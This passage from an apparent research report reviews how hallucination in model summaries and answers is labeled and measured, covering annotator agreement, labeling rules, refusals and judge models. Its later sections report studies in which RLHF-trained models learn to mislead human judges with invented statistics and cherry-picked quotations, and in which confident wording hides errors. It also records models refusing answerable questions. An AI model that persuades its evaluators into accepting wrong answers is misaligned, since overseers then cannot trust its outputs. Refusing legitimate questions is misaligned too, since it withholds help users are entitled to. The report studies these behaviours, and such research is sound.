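Two coauthors and three graduate students labeled the summaries for Cao and colleagues. They first checked whether the article supported a detail and, if it didn't, searched online. One BART summary placed an abandoned chameleon in a Cardiff park. The article named only the park, but the search confirmed the city. Another summary falsely located the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe". When a search was inconclusive, they counted the detail as false, so the share of unsupported details labeled true may be slightly too low.

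Kappa among these annotators was 0.81, higher than in the study by Maynez and colleagues. The annotators here were closer to the project and had an easier unit to work with, because they judged a ready-made list of names and numbers and didn't have to decide where an error begins and ends. But the list leaves out errors in verbs and in the connections between events. Only 2% of the details were intrinsic hallucinations.

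The two studies agree better on how common unsupported content was. BART's summaries contained about 3.5 details each, and 32% of those details were unsupported. If errors were independent, 75% of the summaries would contain at least one error, which is within the range that Maynez and colleagues found for their four systems.

### Sorting errors into seven types

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, studied the kinds of mistakes summarization systems make. They use "factuality" to mean agreement with the article, which this report calls faithfulness. Their examples are based on a short text about vaccines. According to the text, the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak, and scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run trials.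 The text also says that a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready in the year it was written, although trials had begun.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The action or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. |
| Entity | The person or thing involved | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
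| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "They" expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year, with no earlier mention of who "they" are. |
| Discourse link | The order of events, or cause and effect | Scientists ran the trials and then sequenced the DNA. |
| Out of article | The information is absent from the source | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

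The "out of article" type is the same as extrinsic hallucination, and the first five types mostly divide up the intrinsic kind.

Pagnoni and colleagues applied the scheme to 2,250 summaries of 500 news articles. Half of the articles came from XSum and half from CNN/DailyMail, a collection with summaries of about three sentences. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, decided whether each sentence was faithful and then chose the types of any errors. To qualify, they had to complete a tutorial and score above 85% on a test. The researchers kept checking them during the work, using sentences with planted errors.

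At least one sentence was unfaithful in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. The pointer-generator produced unfaithful sentences in more than 96% of its XSum summaries but only 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries. On CNN/DailyMail it copied long stretches of the article, often whole sentences, which tends to keep a summary faithful. A system's hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which collection it was measured on.

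Rates can differ even for the same system on the same collection. Pagnoni and colleagues took their XSum summaries from those that Maynez and colleagues had studied. The BERT-based system's rate rose from 73% in the earlier study to 83%, and the pointer-generator's from 75% to more than 96%. The later study used a smaller sample of articles and different rules. Two of three annotators were now enough to mark a sentence unfaithful, and garbled grammar now counted as an error.

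Workers agreed more on whether a sentence was faithful (kappa 0.58) than on the type of error (kappa 0.39), even when all three had judged the sentence unfaithful. Agreement was lower in an earlier trial, in which workers rated whole summaries on a scale instead of judging each sentence.

The researchers also compared the majority vote of the three workers with one expert's judgments on 201 sentences and found a kappa of 0.86. This is compatible with the much lower figure for individual workers, because a majority vote cancels out many of their mistakes. If each worker were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. The comparison involved only one expert, so it doesn't show whether experts agree with each other.

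### Medical experts and patient summaries

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked two experts to find every unsupported statement in 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. The two disagreed considerably. Both were German medical students in their sixth year who were already working in a hospital. They practiced on 12 examples, marked the summaries separately, and then met to agree on a final list.

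The list had 286 items, almost three per summary. The notes did not support 271 of them and contradicted the other 15. Most were probably not mistakes by the doctors, because the students saw only one section of each patient's notes. A doctor might have taken a dose from another section, or known something that nobody had written down. As in XSum, the people who wrote the summaries had more information than the source contained.

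Both students independently found 155 of the 286 items. Only the first student found 47 others, and only the second found the remaining 84. Working alone, the first student would have missed 29% of the items and the second 16%. Each also marked about 40 items that the two dropped after discussion.

The overlap between the two students' lists gives a rough estimate of how many items both missed. The first student found 202 of the items on the final list, and the second found 155 of those, or 77%. If the second student found the same share of all unsupported items, the true total would be about 311, and both would have missed about 25. The real number is probably higher, since an item that one student misses is likely to be hard for the other to spot.

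Hegselmann and colleagues also measured how much the marked words overlapped with the F1 score, which is 1 when two people mark exactly the same spans and 0 when their spans don't overlap. The students' F1 was 0.48, and it fell to 0.25 when the spans also had to have the same label, chosen from 11.

Some of this disagreement was only about which words to mark. One student might mark "not" while the other marked the subject of the same sentence. When the students matched their items by hand, they recognized more of them as the same, and applying the F1 formula to those matches gives about 0.60. They agreed better on how many items a summary contained, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63. Two annotators can therefore report similar rates while marking partly different errors.

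This level of care was expensive. Each student spent about 18 minutes on each doctor-written summary, even though the researchers had selected short notes.

To test whether unsupported statements in human-written examples teach a model to hallucinate, the researchers then trained one copy of Meta's Llama 2 on the 100 doctor-written summaries and another on the same summaries with the listed items removed. The same two students found 52 hallucinations in 20 summaries by the first copy and 31 in 20 by the second. The second copy left out no more key facts than the first. The result fits the explanation for XSum, but individual summaries varied so much that a difference of this size could be due to chance.

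### Crowd workers and hotel descriptions

Agreement was even lower when crowd workers marked spans in commercial text. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied "highlights" for the hotel search company trivago. A language model writes these one-line selling points from a hotel's description. They recruited 124 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Two people checked each of 496 highlights and marked anything that contradicted the description, did not appear in it, or was misleading. Promotional phrases such as "a local gem" did not count as errors.

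The F1 for overlap between the two annotators' spans was 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones. When the error type also had to match, it fell to about 0.20 and 0.11.

The researchers had taken the usual precautions of running three pilot studies, accepting only workers with good approval records, and paying a bonus for passing two attention checks with obvious answers. In one check, a highlight mentioned views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed. Staff who knew the business reviewed 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a statement in the description marked it as unsupported.

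According to these labels, 42% of the highlights contained an error, which is probably too high unless the workers also missed many real errors. Of the 28 real errors in the reviewed sample, the researchers rated 13 as unlikely to cause complaints and another 13 as likely to cause, at most, complaints without a request for compensation. They rated the other two as likely to lead to a demand for compensation or to put the company's reputation at serious risk.

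More judges can at least show how much people disagree. For an earlier set of 120 highlights, 30 people had each given an overall verdict. After removing those who failed an attention check, Schmidtová and colleagues had 19 to 22 verdicts for each highlight, and these were often split. They scored each highlight by the share of people who saw a hallucination in it instead of forcing a single label.

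Three language models also did the marking task. GPT-4o marked far too much, often for nonsensical reasons. On the shorter descriptions it marked 298 spans, compared with 144 and 161 for the two groups of people. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few spans, but marked them accurately. Google's Gemma 3 came closest to the mix of error types that people marked, although it marked too few statements that the description did not mention.

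Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that none of the models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Their figures support this for longer descriptions. For shorter ones, GPT-4o's overlap with one group of people was 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 between the two groups. This is weak evidence in GPT-4o's favor, because more than half of the human spans in the reviewed sample were wrong. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed the attention check that most of the workers failed. All three models are now old, but the problem with the human labels is still relevant. If the labels are this unreliable, low agreement with them does not prove that a model is a poor judge.

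### Why two annotators agreed so well on novels

*LongNovel* (2026) is a collection of summaries of Chinese and English novels for testing hallucination detectors. Its sources run from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, far longer than a news article. Two researchers in language technology checked 204 of the summaries and agreed closely despite the length of the sources, with a kappa of 0.90. By type of error, kappa ranged from 0.82 for events in the wrong order to 1.00 for several types, including wrong numbers and false causes.

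The main reason is that the task was much easier. The annotators saw summaries in pairs, one labeled in advance as faithful and the other as hallucinated. In one pair about Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, the faithful version has Fanny persuading her husband to give his sisters nothing. In the hallucinated version, she persuades him to provide for them generously, and Edward Ferrars's first name is changed to Robert. By comparing the two, an annotator can immediately see which statements to check.

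About half of the hallucinated summaries in the test set also had artificial errors, which a language model had inserted into human-written summaries according to a chosen error type. For the rest, language models judged which summaries were unfaithful before a person saw them. The annotators had no time limit, and working in pairs helped them filter out ambiguous or subjective cases.

An even balance between faithful and hallucinated summaries also tends to raise kappa. These choices suit a test set, which needs labels that few people would dispute. But the kappa of 0.90 measures how well two people can confirm an error when they have a faithful version for comparison, whereas the medical students had to find errors in a single text without knowing whether it had any.

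### Borderline cases in summaries from 2024

Bao and colleagues instead looked for difficult cases. They started from passages that ten language models had summarized, and kept those for which automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Some of the passages were easy to misread. One mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o's summary wrongly placed the song on Taylor's album.

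Eleven people annotated the collection, with at least two for each summary. Their software highlighted the sentences in the passage closest in meaning to the words they selected. In a pilot, annotators with expertise in hallucination still struggled with summaries about European sports because they didn't know the terms, so the researchers removed those passages. The final set has 660 summaries.

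Besides *unwanted* hallucinations, annotators could use the labels *benign* and *questionable* for borderline cases. Rounding a delay of 2 hours and 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" is questionable. Calling a university's student body diverse, when the passage gives only the relevant statistics, is benign. The choice of which labels to count has a large effect on the rates:

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
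|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 79% | 85% |
| Command R | 74% | 84% | 93% |

Newer models have replaced all of these models, and the rates were not typical even for 2024 because the passages were chosen to be hard. Each rate is based on only about 60 summaries, so the margin of error for GPT-4o is around 12 points.

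Counting benign additions as well as questionable ones raises Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate by 21 points and Mistral 7B's by 7, which nearly closes a gap of about 16 points between the two models. A ranking of models by faithfulness can therefore depend on whether benign additions count as errors.

Even specialists found it hard to apply the labels consistently. One passage describes *Finding Dory* only by its director and writers, and a summary calls it a film. The annotators labeled this addition benign. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of February 2020, and a summary calls them cases of "the disease". The annotators labeled this addition an unwanted extrinsic hallucination, a category that Bao and colleagues reserve for untrue additions. But the cases were of COVID-19, so the addition was true and, by that definition, benign.

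## Judging answers to questions about a supplied text

Like a summary, an answer to a question about a text can be faithful or correct without being both. But some questions have no answer in the source, and the model should decline to answer them. Measuring hallucination in answers therefore requires rules for refusals as well as claims.

### One question, with and without its answer in the source

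*The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) sets out explicit rules for these cases. The paper studies *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and passes the text it finds to a language model along with the user's question. Because a search can fail, Ridder and Schilling gave the models every question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with unrelated text.

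GPT-4o then labeled each sentence of the models' answers by filling in four yes-or-no fields: whether the sentence conflicts with the evidence, whether the evidence supports it, whether it contains factual information, and whether it gives no clear answer. Two fixed tables, one for answerable questions and one for unanswerable questions, turn each combination into a label.

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. In one version, the source is the earlier article about the tower, which gives the year as 1899 instead of 1889. In the other, the source is an article about a bakery. The rules would label four possible answers like this:

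| Answer | Right year? | With the tower article | With the bakery article |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1899. | No | Not hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| It opened in 1889. | Yes | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| It opened in 1899, and Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | No | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| I can't find the opening date in the text. | None given | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |

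The first three rows follow from the definition of closed-domain hallucination. The refusal is harder to classify. In the tower example, "I can't find the opening date in the text" is at least a false statement about the source. But under the rules, a bare "I don't know" is also a hallucination if the question was answerable, even though it adds no information.

An answer can also be faithful to the text but fail to answer the question, such as "The tower stands beside the Seine." Read literally, the rules give this sentence no label, because they discard a supported factual sentence without a clear answer as an impossible combination. About 12% of the sentences from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell into one of the excluded combinations.

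Ridder and Schilling took their questions from Wikipedia sentences whose references all dated from after February 22, 2024, when the tested models had already finished training. The models could not have learned the answers in training, so a specific answer without support in the source was almost certainly a guess. This makes the labels more reliable than they would be for a question like when the Eiffel Tower opened, which most models can answer without a source.

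GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 268 of 274 sentences, and Ridder and Schilling considered the other six debatable. But the task was easy because GPT-4o had the short quotation that contained the right answer, which a person checking a real chatbot would first have to find.

The hallucination rate was about 21% of sentences for Llama 2 7B and 10% for Mistral 7B. The rate also depended on the prompt. Llama 2's rate was 31% with a widely used prompt that told the model to say so if it didn't know the answer, and 16% to 18% with two longer prompts that told it to rely only on the supplied text.

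### Answers and summaries by the same models

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the same six models three tasks, so the models' answers can be compared with their other outputs. The models answered 989 questions about daily life, each with three web passages as the source, summarized 943 news articles, and described 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data and customer reviews. Nobody prompted the models to make mistakes or inserted errors afterwards.

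Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a similar field marked the unsupported words in each of the 17,790 outputs. A third person reviewed the outputs on which they differed considerably. Information that was true but missing from the source counted as a hallucination but received an extra tag so that other researchers could exclude it.

The share of outputs with at least one hallucination was 29% for answers, 30% for summaries and 69% for business descriptions. The averages hide large differences between models:

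| Model | Answers | Summaries | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 22% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 65% | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 31% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 46% | 86% |

All six models are long out of date, but the table is still useful for comparing tasks. It suggests that a model's faithfulness in one task is a poor predictor of its faithfulness in another. Mistral 7B hallucinated far more often in summaries than in answers, while the Llama 2 models hallucinated somewhat more often in answers.

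The high rates for business descriptions are partly due to a labeling rule. Some fields in the data were empty, and models often treated an empty field as "no". If the Wi-Fi field was empty and the model wrote that the restaurant had no Wi-Fi, annotators marked a hallucination. The rule is defensible, since an empty field doesn't show whether the restaurant has Wi-Fi, but the other two tasks have no similar rule.

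Longer answers contained more hallucinations. The shortest third averaged 0.21 unsupported spans per answer, and the longest third averaged 0.87. But length alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Based on the published counts, Llama 2 7B's answers averaged about 170 words and GPT-4's about 85, yet Llama 2 7B still had about ten times as many unsupported spans per hundred words as GPT-4.

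Niu and colleagues report that, for all tasks combined, the two annotators agreed on whether an output contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on the spans in 78.8%. If both annotators flagged about 43% of outputs, the overall rate, the first figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, which is higher than in most of the studies of summaries. Pooling the tasks helps raise the kappa, because two people will easily agree that business descriptions are usually faulty and that GPT-4's answers usually aren't, so agreement on answers alone could be lower.

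Even the paper's leading example is debatable. According to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and give the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which annotators labeled an evident conflict. The answer did merge the two ranges, but a reader who followed it would still have the scan within the source's recommended period.

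### Scoring correctness and faithfulness separately

One label per answer can't show whether a model failed to answer the question or went beyond the source. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024) scored correctness and faithfulness separately for four models on questions about Wikipedia in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*.

In one of their examples, a user asked where the band One Direction is from. GPT-3.5 gave the expected answer, London, and added Mullingar, an Irish town. The addition is partly true, but the supplied passage doesn't mention Mullingar. The answer is therefore correct but only partly faithful to the passage.

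Annotators judged the faithfulness of 600 answers by reading each one alongside a passage that was supposed to contain the answer. They set aside 56 because the passage was irrelevant. Of the remaining 544 answers, the passage fully supported 85.3%, partly supported 9% and did not support 5.7% at all. The strict rule counts the last two groups as unfaithful, for a total of 14.7%. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.71.

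Adlakha and colleagues then looked for a cheap automatic substitute. Their measure, *K-Precision*, is the share of an answer's tokens that also occur in the supplied passage:

K-Precision = (tokens in the answer that also occur in the passage) / (all tokens in the answer).

If each word is a token, "The tower opened in 1899" scores 5/5 against the tower article, and "The tower opened in 1889" scores 4/5. By design, the score does not depend on how much of the passage the answer covers, since a good answer usually needs only a small part of it. An older measure that also rewarded coverage had a slightly negative correlation with people's judgments.

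K-Precision did much better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.50, where 0 means no relation to people's judgments and 1 means a perfect one. Kendall's tau, a similar statistic, was 0.43. As judges, GPT-4 reached 0.55 on both statistics and GPT-3.5 only 0.24. With 544 answers, the gap between K-Precision and GPT-4 is small enough to be due to chance.

A correlation of 0.50 is still too low to trust the score of any single answer. "The tower opened on Wednesday" scores 5/5, because every word occurs somewhere in the article. "It began welcoming guests in 1899" is faithful but scores only 2/6. Adlakha and colleagues point out that a model could also get a perfect score by copying the whole passage.

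K-Precision's bias against rewording matters when Adlakha and colleagues compare models. On questions that people had typed into Google, Flan-T5, which tends to give answers of a few words, scored 94% on K-Precision, while GPT-3.5 scored 66%. GPT-3.5's answers contained more of the expected words, so they describe a trade-off between correctness and faithfulness. Some of that trade-off may be an artifact of the metric. A model that writes full sentences will use ordinary words that aren't in the passage, so GPT-3.5's score doesn't mean that a third of what it wrote was unsupported.

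### Counting refusals

Adlakha and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when a passage didn't contain the answer. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" in that case, and supplied either the right passage or one on a loosely related topic. A question about a Tom Cruise film, for instance, might come with a passage about a Korean film. An ideal model would always refuse with the irrelevant passage and never with the right one. The results for the Google questions were:

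| Model | Refused with an irrelevant passage | Refused with the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92% | 25% |
| Alpaca | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 47% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 58% |

Llama 2 almost never answered from an irrelevant passage, but it also refused most of the questions it could have answered. A test with only unanswerable questions would miss those refusals and make it look nearly perfect. Alpaca's main weakness was that it never refused, which a test with only answerable questions would not reveal.

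The decision to count refusals as hallucinations can therefore affect the rate more than anything else. In a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama 2's unnecessary refusals would make up 29% of its answers. Ridder and Schilling's rules would count all of them as hallucinations, while the plain definition would count none that merely said "I don't know". The 21% rate that Ridder and Schilling found for the same Llama 2 model may include many such refusals, which would help explain why it was twice Mistral's.

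The plain definition has the opposite problem, because a model that refuses every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Reporting unnecessary refusals separately avoids both distortions.

### Checking against a reference answer

Many question-answering tests give the model no source. Researchers have only a *reference answer*, often a few words long, to compare with the model's output. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an automatic judge treats this reference as a complete source.

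Their subject is open-domain hallucination. Three small models answered 300 general-knowledge questions from memory, which produced 900 answers. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two ways to label them:

- *Reference faithfulness*: the answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support at least one of its claims.
- *Factual correctness*: the answer is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and false.

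If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", then "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination by both rules. If the question is "What color is a clear sky?" and the reference is "Blue", then "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination only by the first rule. "I am not sure" is not a hallucination by the second rule, because it asserts nothing false.

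One annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness and could look things up online. A second independently labeled 300 of them, and the kappa between the two was 0.81. Language-model judges then received instructions based on either the faithfulness rule or the correctness rule. GPT-5-mini's kappa with the first annotator was 0.41 under the faithfulness rule and between 0.71 and 0.74 under the correctness rule, depending on how detailed the prompt was.

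Nearly all the extra disagreement under the faithfulness rule came from answers that the judge flagged and the annotator had accepted. To test whether true elaborations were the cause, Valjakka and colleagues removed them and had the judge label the shortened answers. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of acceptable answers that the judge flagged, fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The published figures imply that this test covered 138 acceptable answers, of which the judge flagged 73 before the change and 32 after it. Elaborations thus account for more than half of the false positives.

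Stronger judges did not necessarily agree more with the annotator. Under the faithfulness rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 acceptable answers by Mistral 7B, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28. Both had instructions not to use outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 may have followed them more literally, since almost any full sentence contains something that a three-word reference doesn't support.

Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for tasks with a supplied text, and they don't extend their criticism to those tasks. A judge that flags a true claim that isn't in the text is working correctly there. The 52.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often judges are wrong about supplied texts.

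To measure faithfulness, a judge needs the full source the model was given. Otherwise, it may flag faithful statements as hallucinations. Suppose a model has a whole article about a tower and answers "1899. The tower stands beside the Seine." The article supports both statements, but a judge that sees only the reference answer "1899" would flag the second.

The effect of answer length probably also applies to questions about a supplied text. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers with up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers with at least 96 tokens. A longer answer contains more claims to check, whether against a document or against facts about the world.

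### When the source contradicts what the model has learned

To be faithful to the tower article, a model has to answer 1899, even though its training data almost certainly contained the right year many times. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such conflicts make models less faithful. The models had to turn short structured facts into sentences, which is simpler than answering questions but also requires following the input over what they learned in training.

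One study took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made false versions by swapping in other names, places or dates of the same kind. Nine models wrote texts from 912 matched sets of facts in four languages. Kimi K3, a language model, then rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.49 for texts based on true facts and 4.44 for those based on false ones.

Some errors look like corrections from memory. Given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year. It also rejected 1848 as an album's release date because the singer had not yet been born. But such cases were too rare to change the average much, and telling the models to treat the input as authoritative made almost no difference.

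The choice of judge mattered more. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings of the same texts gave a difference of 0.177, but its ratings agreed poorly with people's on a fresh sample, with a weighted kappa of 0.35 compared with 0.71 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was also biased. Relative to human annotators' ratings, its ratings favored texts based on true facts over those based on false ones by about 0.19 points. That bias is larger than the effect measured with Kimi K3, so the true effect could be zero.

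The result may not apply to famous facts. Kochelka and colleagues chose local knowledge partly because models know less of it, and the best model could sort the inputs into true, false and fictional only 54% of the time. A model can't favour the right date if it never learned that date. However, ratings for the large models were nearly the same whether a model had classified the input as true or false, which is some evidence against a strong effect. A direct test would use well-known facts, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening date.

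### Right answer, wrong place

An answer about a long document is hard to check unless the model also shows where it found the information. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files, which average about 41 pages, and requires the model to support each answer with the coordinates of a box around the relevant paragraph, table or figure. The main score, *strict attributed accuracy*, credits an answer only if both it and the location are right.

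An automatic process built the test. It hid each piece of evidence in turn and checked whether a strong model could still answer, to identify the essential parts of a document. It also dropped questions that one large model could answer without any document, although another model might still be able to answer some of the remaining questions that way.

| Model | Answer score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
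| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models answered about equally well but differed greatly in how often they also cited the right location. Ma and colleagues call a correct answer with a wrong location an *attribution hallucination*. In this report's terms, the answer is faithful because the document supports it, but the citation is false, and a reader who follows it will find nothing that backs up the answer.

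The strict score also depends on giving exact coordinates on a page, a skill that has little to do with faithfulness. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* (2026), Qwen3-VL-235B found the right page for just under 58% of questions, far above its strict score of 22.5. It often seems to have found the right page but missed the place on it. Finding the page is also a problem, since narrowing the search to the relevant material raised a smaller Qwen model's score by over 13 points.

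*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) describes a method in which a model points to its evidence by quoting the supporting text instead of giving coordinates, and software locates the quotation on the page. Further training with this method raised the strict score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 22.4 to 33.8, so about two-thirds of its responses still had a wrong answer, a wrong location or both.

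## Experiments on what human judges miss

A hallucination rate based on human labels includes only the errors that people notice. Agreement figures don't show how many they miss, because two annotators can agree perfectly and still overlook the same invented date. To measure missed errors, researchers need outputs with known errors or a more careful set of labels for comparison. They can then change one thing, such as the tone of the output or the help that judges receive, and see whether it affects how many errors people catch.

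In the experiments below, people missed a large share of the errors, and they missed more when the text sounded confident or when training had made it more persuasive. These results matter for interpreting the fall in hallucination rate from 41% to 21%, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT to produce outputs that labelers liked.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of model outputs and asked crowd workers to check them for errors. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications, and answered "how to" questions. For some outputs, a hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". For others, it told the model to be cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language.

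Workers gave a yes-or-no answer for each type of error. A *factual error* was a false statement, regardless of what the request said, and workers could search online to check. An *inconsistency* misrepresented or changed information in the request, which included the article or specification if there was one. Inconsistency is closer to intrinsic than to extrinsic hallucination.

A change of tone might also affect how many errors a model actually makes, so the researchers carefully labeled 300 of the outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs with an error, excluding those in which the model refused the request.

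| Tone | Factual errors, workers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, workers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more assertive, the workers marked fewer errors and the researchers found more. If the researchers were right, the workers caught at most 58% of the inconsistencies in cautious outputs and at most 13% in assertive ones. These figures are upper bounds because some of the outputs that workers flagged may have contained no inconsistencies. Language complexity had no clear effect on how many factual errors the workers marked.

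Individual workers probably noticed errors somewhat more often than these figures show. Hosking and colleagues collected about four answers for each output and kept the most common one, counting a tie as half an error. If each worker had a 30% chance of noticing an error, the combined labels would count only about 22% of errors.

The researchers' labels are also uncertain. They cover only about 60 outputs for each tone, so the difference between 15% and 19% could easily be chance, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But the error rates from the workers' labels are based on more than 200 outputs per tone, and they fell by about two-thirds from cautious to assertive. The researchers' labels give no evidence that the real number of errors also fell.

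In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognized fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), researchers recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read model-written text. Brain responses to hallucinated words differed from those to other words only when the reader recognized the hallucination. This suggests that people who miss an error often don't sense that anything is wrong, so asking them to recheck what felt doubtful may not help much.

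A bad impression may have the opposite effect, leading people to report errors that aren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response to a different request. Workers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request.

### How much errors count in overall preference

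RLHF usually relies on overall preferences, so for training to discourage an error, the error also has to affect which outputs people prefer. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark ten types of error and another group rate overall quality from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score.

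Refusing a reasonable request lowered the scores most. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. Training a model on such scores would reward attempting every task more than staying within the source.

The low weight doesn't prove that people care little about made-up information, because the estimate relied on error marks from workers who probably missed many errors. Missed errors make the effect of an error on quality look smaller than it is. For training, though, it makes little difference whether people overlook made-up information or forgive it, because the model receives a good score either way.

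Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. Training on human preferences could therefore make models sound more confident, which would make their errors harder to catch. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of rated quality. This evidence is only suggestive because the two models differed in many other ways.

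### Judging answers before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after RLHF. For each question from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one and wrote an argument for its choice.

The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the answers, after removing applicants who did badly in a trial round or simply agreed with the model. The judges could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a parallel experiment on computer programs, other judges had ten minutes.

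Wen and colleagues trained the model with two different rewards. One came from a reward model that had learned to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. The other came from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Neither reward made the model choose the right answer much more often, but both made people accept more of its wrong answers:

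| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |

The paper's summary gives the first rise as "24.1%", which is a difference in percentage points. The relative increase is 59%. Wen and colleagues call the share of wrong answers accepted the *false-positive rate* because they count an acceptance as a positive, whereas Valjakka and colleagues count a flag as a positive.

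Both comparisons use the roughly 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With one judgment per answer, the margin of error for the 24-point rise would be about 13 points. More than 70% of the judges made more mistakes after the model was trained, whichever reward was used, so the effect was not due to a few gullible judges. After the model was trained on verdicts, the judges were wrong about 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than random guessing.

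The experiment measured whether people could recognize a wrong answer, not whether they could find made-up information. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, a closed-domain hallucination that persuaded a judge. In another, it supported a wrong answer with selectively chosen but real fragments of the passage. The experiment counted both as wrong answers, and would have counted a right answer with an invented quotation as correct. Someone looking only for inventions could search the passage for each quotation, which may be easier than working out the answer. The 24-point difference is therefore indirect evidence about hallucination labels.

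The three-minute time limit is another reason for caution. At about 240 words a minute, a person can read about 700 words in that time, less than a fifth of a typical passage. The judges used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they didn't put in less effort, but they had to rely on the model's argument for much of the passage's content. OpenAI's summarization prompts averaged only about 300 words, so a labeler could read one in full, and a persuasive output would probably have had less influence. The experiment is a better guide to how people judge answers about long reports or contracts.

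### Doubts about the training set-up

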